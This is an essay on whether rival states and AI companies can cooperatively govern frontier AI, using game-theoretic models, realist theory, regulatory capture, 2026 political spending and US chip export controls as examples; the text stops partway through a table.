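# Can self-interested actors govern advanced AI cooperatively?

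## What cooperative governance asks of self-interested actors

Cooperative governance of advanced AI is rule-making in which the parties bound by a rule, whether states, companies or publics, help write and uphold it. The alternative is a rule imposed from outside, such as a law that a parliament passes over an industry's objections. Outside rules can govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, only to a limited extent. A handful of companies build these systems, nearly all of them in the United States and China, and no higher authority can impose a rule on both states. A common rule would therefore need both states to accept it.

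Whether self-interested actors can govern advanced AI cooperatively is disputed. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, describes cooperation on AI as "near impossible" at present. The United States hosts many of the leading companies and can regulate them at will, so it has little to gain from an international constraint. China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights (the learned numbers in a trained AI system). Companies resist costly rules while the market rewards secrecy and speed. The institute thinks durable governance may come only in response to a crisis.

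Both sides of the argument can cite events from November 2026. On 19 November Donald Trump told a summit of Pacific-rim leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He met Xi Jinping the same day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent saw no contradiction, because in his view the pledge had nothing to do with the competition. A sceptic could answer that the pledge was possible only because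 neither side had to give up anything in that competition.

Cooperative governance already exists in several forms, most of them weak. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes an agreement between states, the dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports a joint company commitment from the same month. Executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of controls and audits ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). The European Union consulted the public on its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose drafters took comments from close to a thousand companies, academics and civil-society groups. At the United Nations, the obvious consensus body, members adopted a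 Global Digital Compact without a vote in 2024 and have since set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

All of these eventually require someone to forgo a short-term gain. Defection here means breaking an agreement, or refusing restraint, while others restrain themselves.

### Self-interest, rule-gaming and tribalism

People who call cooperative governance unrealistic often have different failures in mind, and they tend to run them together.

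The failure that gets the most attention is an actor defecting because it gains by doing so. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) examines several versions of this. A state or company can free-ride on the safety efforts of others. It can cheat, for instance by using more computing power to build a model than the agreement allows. It can also reduce safeguards to develop faster. An actor can do any of these without being hostile or misunderstanding the agreement, and it can defect precisely because it expects the other side to comply.

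Rule-gaming is a different problem because the actor signs the agreement and can later show that it complied. Suppose a rule caps the computing power that a developer may use in any one training run. The developer could split the work into two runs, each just under the cap, and combine the results, which would follow the rule's wording but defeat its purpose. Loose drafting makes this easier. For example, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the White House Accord calls for external auditors but sets up no common auditor or single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still comply with the text. This weakness in the design is not evidence that any signatory has exploited it.

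Tribalism here means refusing a deal because of who offers it, even if the terms suit the group and it would accept them from a friendlier source. Trump's word "globalist" looks like a case, since it describes who wrote a rule more than what the rule contains. But the country that leads in AI also has an ordinary interest in avoiding outside limits, and the same speech would serve that interest equally well. The two motives are hard to tell apart from the outside. The cleanest test would be to offer identical terms under another sponsor's name and see whether the answer changes.

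The distinction matters mostly for remedies. A heavier penalty for breach may stop a cheat, but it does little about a company that never technically breaches the agreement, and it could confirm a suspicious group's belief that the whole agreement is a trap.

### What "feasible" can mean

The word "feasible" is ambiguous in a similar way. Calling an agreement infeasible may mean that the parties will never accept it, that they will accept it but not keep it, or that they will keep it and be no safer. An agreement can do well on one of these counts and badly on another.

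Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager compare several possible regimes for governing AI. In their judgement, a non-proliferation regime with norms of use, modelled on the nuclear treaties, is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies. It might do less for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, partly because ordinary people can run AI on ordinary devices. Limits on development itself, backed by verification (checking by inspection, measurement or intelligence that a party does what it agreed to do), would address more of the risk, but great powers have not so far submitted to monitoring as invasive as those limits would probably need. An international monopoly, in which one organisation controls the cutting edge, would need less intrusive monitoring, but states could lose some sovereignty, which would make them less willing to join. The three researchers conclude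 that it is too soon to say which regime is the most feasible, and that seems right because each has different strengths.

Bodies that decide by consensus face a similar trade-off, since weaker agreements are easier to reach but are expected to reduce risk less. Chatham House warns that UN negotiations on AI may sink to the lowest common denominator, producing a text that wins broad support because it requires so little.

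The Shenzhen pledge is a small test case. Bessent says the two presidents agreed to it, but the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is more general and says that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. It is hard for either military to know whether the other will keep the pledge, because satellites can't photograph a commander's approval and the word "major" is open to dispute. Because the pledge concerns the use of AI in war, people worried about accidental escalation may value it highly. It offers almost nothing to those worried about the race to build more capable systems, since it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

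### Good faith

A government or company acts in good faith when it is honest about what it wants and intends to keep to the purpose of an agreement, not only its wording. This does not require generosity, or even goodwill. A shopkeeper who sells purely for profit acts in good faith if he delivers the goods as described. Evidence that a government or company is self-interested is therefore not by itself evidence of bad faith, although arguments about AI governance often treat it that way.

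On paper, treaty law already addresses rule-gaming by making good faith a duty. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to perform it in good faith. Article 31 requires them to interpret it in good faith too, reading its terms in their ordinary meaning, in context, and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. In 1997, the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, and took Article 26 to mean that the treaty's purpose and the parties' intentions should prevail over its literal application.

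Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires good faith only in performing treaties in force between states, so it does not cover agreements that companies sign with a president or with one another. The International Court of Justice also held, in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, that good faith creates no obligation where none would otherwise exist, so a state that stays out of a treaty owes nothing under it. The Court can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A party that doubts its rival's good faith therefore cannot expect a court to enforce it, and has to ask what the rival stands to gain.

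### Two games with one set of numbers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a compact way to frame that question. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to defect, without first seeing the other's choice. The numbers below, which are illustrative and not measured, show how much each rival values the result, with A's figure first.

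| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a conventional name. When one side defects and the other holds back, the defector gets the temptation (5) and the other side gets the sucker's payoff (0). Each side gets the reward (3) if both hold back and the punishment (1) if both defect.

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, so both defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 each would get from joint restraint. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. The name comes from a story about two suspects who are each offered leniency for informing on the other.

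A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Joint defection is the only one in this game, since a side that switched to restraint would fall from 1 to 0. Under joint restraint, either side could defect and rise from 3 to 5. In the two lopsided outcomes, the restrained side could defect and rise from 0 to 1. Both sides would prefer joint restraint to joint defection, but promises alone do not secure it, because a side can still get 5 by breaking its promise while the other keeps its own.

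Now lower the temptation from 5 to 2 and leave everything else alone.

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by restraining if B restrains (3 against 2) and by defecting if B defects (1 against 0). This is a Stag Hunt, a game in which each side does better by matching the other's choice. Rousseau described hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them hold their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a hare. Joint restraint and joint defection are both Nash equilibria. Neither side gains by cheating on a partner who will hold back, but a side that doubts its partner has good reason to defect first.

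Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to A, and defection is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. With a temptation of 2.8, *p* must be above about 83 per cent, and once the temptation reaches 3, nothing short of certainty is enough. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is worth 4*p* + 1, which exceeds 3*p* at every value of *p*, so A does better by defecting however much it trusts B.

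Unlike the rivals in the model, real rivals meet more than once, number more than two, and may face different payoffs. Unequal payoffs can prevent cooperation even when one side wants it. If A has a temptation of 5 and B a temptation of 2, A defects whatever B does. B expects this and defects too, although B would gladly have kept a bargain.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement about AI governance is about the size of the temptation payoff. Chatham House describes what the winner of the US–Chinese competition would gain as a national strategic advantage that rivals could not match, which would put the temptation near 5 or well above it. People who think restraint can serve each side's own interest tend to doubt that winning would bring such an advantage. A state that wins the race with a system it cannot control may gain very little, and if its own leaders come to believe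 this, the temptation falls below 3 without any treaty.

The chance of detection can also make restraint worthwhile. Suppose that, with probability *d*, B would discover a breach in time to respond and would then defect too, leaving the cheat with 1 instead of 5. Cheating on a partner who restrains is now worth 5 − 4*d* on average. That drops below the reward of 3 once *d* passes one half, and at three quarters it equals 2, the temptation in the Stag Hunt. The side that keeps its word also does better because it can respond part-way through. When *d* is three quarters, its average payoff against a cheat rises from 0 to 0.75, and A needs only a 20 per cent belief in B's restraint to make restraint worthwhile, compared with 50 per cent in the plain Stag Hunt. Cooperation can therefore require much less trust when detection is good. Whether anyone could detect secret AI development that reliably,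 and early enough for a response to matter, is a separate and largely technical question.

Where detection is poor, the parties have to rely on *p*, and the best evidence of its value is whether states and companies have kept earlier promises. Sceptics have a strong first argument here, because Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute.

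## The case that rival states will race whatever they sign

Sceptics explain that record without assuming that any government is wicked or foolish. No authority above states can enforce a promise, and a state that falls behind in AI may never catch up, so each government faces the Prisoner's Dilemma. It races because it fears being the only one to hold back, even if it would rather nobody raced. Its leaders could sign a treaty in good faith and later restart the research because they cannot be sure what is happening in the other side's laboratories.

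The argument is much older than modern AI, and a standard version appears in Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). As a realist, he explains world politics mainly by competition for power among states. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state can do others some harm, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, that states want above all to survive, and that they think strategically about how to survive. None of these assumptions alone makes a state aggressive, but he argues that together they lead states to fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can relative to others.

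Mearsheimer's argument relies heavily on the assumption that states cannot be sure of each other's intentions. He argues that no state can rule out that another is malign, though he does not claim that any is, and that a benign government can change its aims quickly. Proof that Xi or Trump sincerely meant a pledge would therefore do little to reassure a rival, since a successor could take over the laboratories without sharing that commitment.

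Mearsheimer accepts that rivals cooperate. He explains the superpowers' Cold War arms control agreements as deals that roughly matched the existing distribution of power and dealt with worries about cheating. His claim is therefore narrower than "states never keep treaties", and harder to refute by listing treaties that states kept. He borrows Charles Lipson's phrase "special peril of defection" to describe the danger in military affairs, where weapons can shift the balance of power so quickly that a state that cheats may be able to defeat its victim before the victim recovers. If AI capability can jump in the same way, agreements to limit it carry the same danger.

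Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, argues that three of the theory's five assumptions (uncertainty about intentions, the primacy of survival and the rationality of leaders) are either untenable or too weak to support its conclusions. He thinks the theory treats national survival as an absolute goal, when governments in practice have scarce resources and many aims. That criticism seems fair. A government that trades some security for prosperity every year might also trade some for a lower risk of an AI disaster. But the sceptic's argument requires only that leaders give survival heavy weight when they think it is at stake.

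### Relative gains and the security dilemma

Mearsheimer identifies two obstacles to cooperation, cheating and relative gains. The Prisoner's Dilemma already captures cheating. A government thinks in absolute terms when it considers only its own gain from a deal, and in relative terms when it also considers its rival's. A state worried about the balance of power may refuse a beneficial agreement because its rival would gain more.

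The Stag Hunt described earlier shows how much damage this can do. Joint restraint gives each side 3, defecting against a restrained partner gives 2, and joint defection gives 1. Suppose each state subtracts from its own payoff a fraction *k* of whatever its rival receives. Joint restraint is then worth 3 − 3*k*, while defecting against a restrained partner is still worth 2, because the partner gets nothing. Once *k* exceeds one third, defection is the better choice and the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. When *k* is one half, joint restraint is worth 1.5 to each side and joint defection 0.5, so both still prefer joint restraint to joint defection, but each could get 2 by defecting while the other remains restrained. When *k* reaches one, a rival's gain hurts a state as much as an equal gain of its own helps, so the two have nothing left to bargain about.

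Only the intensity of the rivalry changes in this example, while the technology and its dangers stay the same. Persuading both governments that joint restraint would benefit them may therefore not be enough if each believes it would also benefit its rival.

Even states with no wish to get ahead can end up racing. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the classic account of this security dilemma in 1978. What one state does to protect itself often makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. The problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI may meet the second condition, because a model that finds flaws in software can be used both to repair its owners' networks and to break into other people's. Chinese officials watching an American laboratory build such a model cannot tell whether it will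 also be used against China. They would probably build their own, and American officials would then face the same uncertainty.

Reassurance can in principle resolve a security dilemma, unlike a contest over relative gains, because neither side wants what the other fears. Sceptics reply that reassurance is easy to fake.

### Bargains that a rising state cannot keep

War is wasteful, so two governments that foresee its likely result should be able to agree on a division that leaves each better off than fighting. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, sorts explanations for why they fail to do so into two broad groups. In the first, each side has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. In the second, the two sides know enough to find a deal but cannot bind themselves to keep it.

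The commitment problem that matters most here arises when a party cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once its power has grown. The political scientist James Fearon set out the idea in an influential 1995 article, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) extended it. A rising state would like to placate a stronger one by promising it future benefits, but once it has risen, it can do better by breaking the promise. The stronger state foresees this and uses its power while it still has it.

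A numerical example shows how a sincere promise can fail. Suppose states A and B are dividing benefits worth 100, of which 10 arrive this year and 90 in later years. Either can force a war or some other all-out contest for dominance. The contest destroys a fifth of the benefits still to come, and the winner takes the rest. A would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a contest this year. Both sides expect B's AI programme to mature within the year, after which A's chance would fall to 20 per cent.

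| | Contest this year | Contest next year |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits at stake** | 100 | 90 |
| **A can expect** | 56 | 14.4 |
| **B can expect** | 24 | 57.6 |
| **Destroyed** | 20 | 18 |

A contest this year is worth 56 to A (0.7 × 0.8 × 100) and 24 to B, so both would do better under any division that gives A between 56 and 76. B might offer A 60 and promise never to use its new AI to demand more. But only 10 can change hands this year, and the other 50 must come out of the later 90. By then B can expect 57.6 from a contest and will not settle for less, which leaves A with at most 32.4. Even with all of this year's 10, A would get no more than 42.4. That is less than the 56 it expects from a contest now, so A forces one, and both end up worse off than under B's offer.

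Powell's condition is that the shift in power must be sufficiently large and rapid. In this example, bargaining breaks down when the increase in what B can secure by force is greater than what a contest this year would destroy. B's figure rises by 33.6 and a contest destroys 20. Had A's chance of winning slipped only to 60 per cent, B's figure would have risen by just 4.8, and A could have received as much as 71.2 in peace. The bargain fails once A's chance next year falls below about 39 per cent. (The example leaves out any preference for earlier benefits over later ones.)

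An AI treaty might avoid the problem by preventing the shift in power. If both programmes freeze, B never acquires the power that would tempt it to break the treaty. The sceptic would reply that a freeze preserves whatever lead exists on the day it begins, which the state behind may not accept. Terms that let the laggard catch up are no easier for the leader to accept, because they strengthen its rival in later negotiations. Powell treats bargaining over things that confer future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, as another case of the same mechanism. Advanced chips and the weights of leading models look like good modern examples.

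People often describe the AI race as a contest for a prize that nobody can share. Powell argues that conflict over such a prize is really a commitment problem. As long as fighting uses up or destroys resources, there is some arrangement that both sides prefer to it, such as tossing a coin for the prize, but nothing would bind the loser to accept the result.

He also warns that more information does not always calm rivals. As Britain grew more certain about Hitler's aims during 1939, it became more willing to fight him. An American government that learned exactly what China planned to do with advanced AI might be reassured, or it might decide that its fears had been too mild.

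As Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War*, the standard models predict that rising states will keep the peace because time is on their side. Yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War and went to war anyway. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting which side would break a bargain over AI first, but it gives little reason to think the bargain would hold.

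### RAND's model of the race

The models so far treat AI as one more source of power. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American public policy research organisation RAND, model the race itself in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks.

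In the basic version, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives *W*, and the other receives *L*, a smaller but positive amount that reflects the benefits of adopting AGI after the other country builds it. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for harms such as an uncontrolled system, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

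The table uses illustrative values, with *W* at 100, *L* at 20, *x* at 0.25 and *c* at 10.

| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to baseline** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both states accelerate and each gets 50 instead of the 60 that joint restraint would have given them. The dilemma arises whenever (0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *L*) exceeds *c*. The left-hand side is the extra expected prize from accelerating alone, here 0.25 × 80 = 20. If *c* exceeds this amount, the game is a Stag Hunt and joint restraint can be stable.

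Even in the Stag Hunt, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same. The rival's haste already endangers both countries, so going slowly would reduce the country's chance of winning without preventing any harm. This assumes that one reckless developer is as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two might be worse, in which case a country would have some reason to stay careful even when its rival did not.

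The usual solution to a Prisoner's Dilemma is repetition. If two players meet repeatedly with no known last round, each can threaten to punish cheating in later rounds, and patient players can sustain cooperation. Cooperation fails if they know which round is last. Neither player will cooperate in that round whatever happened earlier, so the threat of punishment can't deter cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

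AGI complicates matters because its arrival ends the game at an unknown date. Abraham and colleagues model a repeated version of the game in which AGI has a fixed probability of arriving in each round, and the countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress until it does. They consider a "grim trigger" agreement, in which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good.

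Suppose the interim return per round is 2 for each country when both keep to the baseline, 1 for each when both accelerate, and 4 for a country that accelerates alone. The other numbers stay as they were. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 78 to a country and breaking it is worth about 64. If the chance is 80 per cent, keeping it is worth 60.5 and breaking it about 67. An agreement that works while AGI looks distant can therefore fail when AGI seems close and its supporters would need it most, even though neither side's values have changed.

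Cooperation is harder to sustain in the model when the countries fix their pace at the outset and cannot punish each other. With the same numbers, joint restraint fails at every arrival rate, because a country that accelerates alone earns more along the way and has the better chance at the end. Cooperation would be easier if a country earned more at the baseline pace than by accelerating alone, as it might if customers strongly preferred the more careful country's systems.

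RAND's researchers think incentives will favour acceleration until the two countries share an understanding of the risks and can verify each other's conduct, but they do not conclude that a race is inevitable. Their model gives both countries the same payoffs, information and beliefs about risk. Washington and Beijing may differ on all of these and, as with the unequal payoffs described earlier, one country's willingness to race is enough to start a race.

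### How a long future delays a deal

In the RAND model, the terms of cooperation are fixed in advance and countries choose whether to keep to them. Real governments have to agree on the terms first. In a 1998 article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon argued that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. A cheat has more to lose, but the terms also matter for longer, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

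Suppose two states each get 1 a year without an agreement and 3 a year under equal terms, while terms that favour A would give A 4 and B 2. If A refuses the equal terms for a year, it loses 2. If B then gives way, A gains an extra 1 in every year the agreement lasts. Holding out isn't worthwhile if the agreement lasts one year, because A would lose 2 to gain at most 1. If it lasts ten years, holding out is worthwhile even if B gives way only one time in four, because A's expected gain is a quarter of 10, or 2.5, which is more than the 2 it loses. B can make the same calculation, so both may hold out for a long time.

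Rival states negotiating an AI agreement would have plenty to hold out over. The leader would prefer to freeze capabilities now, while the state behind would prefer to freeze them once it had caught up. They would also have to settle who inspects what and how many chips each may keep. Development would presumably continue while they argued, so a delay that might only be expensive in trade talks could be much more serious here. Fearon's argument implies delay more than permanent failure, though, and two frightened governments might settle quickly.

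### Whether a lead would be decisive

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree among themselves about the race and its dangers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers. Fearon's paper counts against how sceptics use his earlier work.

Fearon argues that AGI will not undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that threat, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together at full scale. A defence that stopped every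 missile could still fail against a bomb smuggled into a port. The threatened state would also respond by using decoys, moving randomly or better isolating its command systems from outside networks. Fearon's argument also covers superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans in virtually all economically relevant domains.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how little wealth and conventional strength count against a nuclear state. Its economy is tiny beside that of the United States, but its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that grew enormously rich from AGI could not safely invade China or the United States. Fearon therefore sees little reason for costly measures based on the fear that a rival will get AGI first. He worries more about terrorists with access to biological weapons, a danger he thinks could give Washington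 and Beijing a common interest in controls.

If he is right, the temptation to defect is much smaller than the sceptical argument supposes, though he does not rule it out entirely. AI-enhanced targeting could help China seize Taiwan, for example, and a one-sided advantage in cyber operations might greatly strengthen conventional forces for a while. His argument also does not show that a state would be content to come second in economic power. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the same collection, stresses that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AGI than on what the technology can really do. A government that mistakenly believed AGI would give it a decisive advantage would still race to build it.

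Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and the technology runs through much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but those checking an AI model might need to see its code, its training data and how its owners use it, which could expose military weaknesses and trade secrets. Governments may therefore refuse inspections even if they would like the restraint that inspections would make possible.

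As an alternative to an unrestricted race, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, perhaps with digital watermarks or dedicated hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from valuable markets. Clearer distinctions would partly address the security dilemma, because rivals could better see what they faced. But they would do little to slow the race to AGI, since a country could label its military systems honestly and still build them as fast as it liked.

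### Keeping the lead

Many sceptics conclude that the safer side should stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He dismissed an international safety treaty as unrealistic because governments convinced of AI's power would also believe they might never recover from falling months behind. He also thought either side could break out of the agreement too easily. He wanted the United States to build a comfortable lead and, if necessary, give up part of it to make its systems safe. The essay dates from an earlier stage of the technology, but arguments against a treaty still use its reasoning.

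In 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, favoured both slower, more coordinated development of frontier AI and controls that keep advanced chips from China. The controls are supposed to provide the time that the slower pace uses up. This makes some sense under the RAND model. If a country can keep to the baseline and still expect to win nearly half the time, *x* is close to one half and accelerating gains it very little.

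The strategy also has problems. A rival under pressure may cut its own safeguards to catch up, and an accident would harm the leader too. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one country can withhold the technology from others, and in 2025 they pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had built competitive models despite American export controls. The commitment problem also applies, because a state that expects a rival's lead to become overwhelming has a reason to act before that happens, by sabotage if not by war.

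In the same collection, Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for moving quickly. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race could reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage, by contrast, sees speed itself as the danger, because it rewards companies and countries for skipping safety work. Kreps's argument also depends on rivals being open about their progress, and it is hard to see why they would be if they thought winning the race would be decisive.

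### What the argument has to assume

The sceptical case assumes that the prize is so large that coming second is close to ruin, or at least that leaders believe this. If they don't, they are less tempted to defect, and the shift in power may be too small to wreck a bargain. Fearon's paper is a serious challenge to the military version of this case, but it deals less with fears of economic or political domination, which could be enough to keep governments racing.

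The case for racing also depends on leaders thinking they are unlikely to lose control of what they build. The RAND model includes that danger in *c*, and a government that rates it highly enough no longer gains by racing against a restrained rival. Mearsheimer's realism does not predict how leaders will rate the danger. States that want above all to survive have as much reason to fear an uncontrollable system as a foreign army, if their leaders believe the danger is real.

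The argument also requires that a secret advance (hidden development by a party that had agreed to hold back) be slow or difficult to detect reliably, since a party gains less from cheating when the other side can respond in time. Vaynman and Volpe set much the same conditions for their cartel. Any secret advantage must be short-lived and limited in size, because a large advantage that a cheater could use quickly would make the agreement too dangerous to sign.

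## The case that rules will be gamed by those they bind

Catching secret projects would not help much if a party could pursue the same projects openly, within the wording of the agreement. The worry is greatest for companies, because any agreement on frontier AI would apply to them through detailed technical rules, and they usually know better than a regulator how those rules will work in practice. Sceptics therefore argue that even a signed and monitored rule fails if the party it binds can choose how to meet it.

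A company facing a costly rule has four main ways to escape it. While officials are still writing the rule, the company can push for a weaker version that will be cheaper to obey for years. Once the rule is in force, it can satisfy whatever the rule measures without serving its purpose, which preserves most of its profit at little legal risk. If passing honestly would cost more than it will accept, it can hide what it is doing and bet that the savings will exceed the penalty. It can also move the activity somewhere the rule does not apply.

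### Shaping the rule

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. Capture means that a regulator or rule comes to serve the industry it was meant to restrain. Stigler argued that industries seek regulation because the state can offer them subsidies, fixed prices or barriers against new competitors, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. His evidence included a comparison of the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers had many lorries, and tighter where railways competed with lorries by carrying freight over short distances.

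Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why the public does not simply outvote the industry. Suppose a weak safety rule saves five AI developers a total of $1 billion and costs 100 million people $20 each. The public loses twice what the developers gain. But each developer gains $200 million and has good reason to spend $10 million on lobbying, while a person who would lose $20 has little reason to spend an afternoon opposing the rule, especially since one letter is unlikely to change the result.

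The 2026 US congressional midterms fit Olson's theory better than Stigler's. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

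Totals for AI-related political spending vary with what each count includes. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (2026) cites CNBC's figure of about $78.5 million spent on federal candidates, from official filings up to 20 October. After the vote, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that Public First said it had spent over $63 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers and a few wealthy individuals to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors.

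A handful of donors organised on a scale that the public could not match, but they disagreed about regulation, and the side that wanted more of it spent at least as much as the other side. Their money had mixed results. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, lost his primary despite Public First's support, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and at least 41 won, though many held safe seats. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, which suggests that a diffuse public can have influence once it is angry enough.

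However, the election is weaker evidence against capture than it looks. As NDTV Profit notes, a bill must pass both houses and survive a possible veto, so friendly legislators are more useful for blocking a law than for passing one. Companies may also do better in consultations over technical detail, which few voters follow.

### Meeting the measure and missing the purpose

A rule has to rely on something an inspector can measure, which is rarely the same as what the rule is meant to achieve. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually taken to mean that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target.

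Suppose three developers have 20, 40 and 60 hours to spend on safety. An hour of general safety work makes a system one unit safer and adds one point to its score on a published test. An hour of drilling the system on the published questions adds three points and makes it no safer. While nothing depends on the score, nobody drills, and the scores match real safety exactly. Then a regulator decides to license only systems that score at least 60.

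| Hours available | Score before | Safety before | Hours of drilling | Score after | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

All three systems now pass with the same score, so the test no longer distinguishes between them, and average safety has fallen from 40 to 30. This happened because drilling adds more points than general work does for the same effort. Otherwise, nobody would have a reason to prefer it.

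Something similar happened with American controls on AI chips. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, released a rule that from 21 October required a licence to sell China any chip that met two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). It also had to score at least 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, since it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and its peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second gave it a TPP of 4,992.

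The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing just one. Within about a month of the rule's release, it was offering China the A800, an A100 with the data rate cut to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it did the same to the newer and much faster H100 to make the H800. The limit on data rates was supposed to hamper the training of large models, which spreads the work over many chips. But DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model, one of the strongest of its time, on 2,048 H800s.

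The Bureau dropped the data-rate condition in October 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reports that the Bureau described the changes as closing loopholes. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92. Sellers had to notify the Bureau before shipping somewhat weaker chips: those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

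Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under both lower thresholds.

| Chip | TPP | Data rate (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
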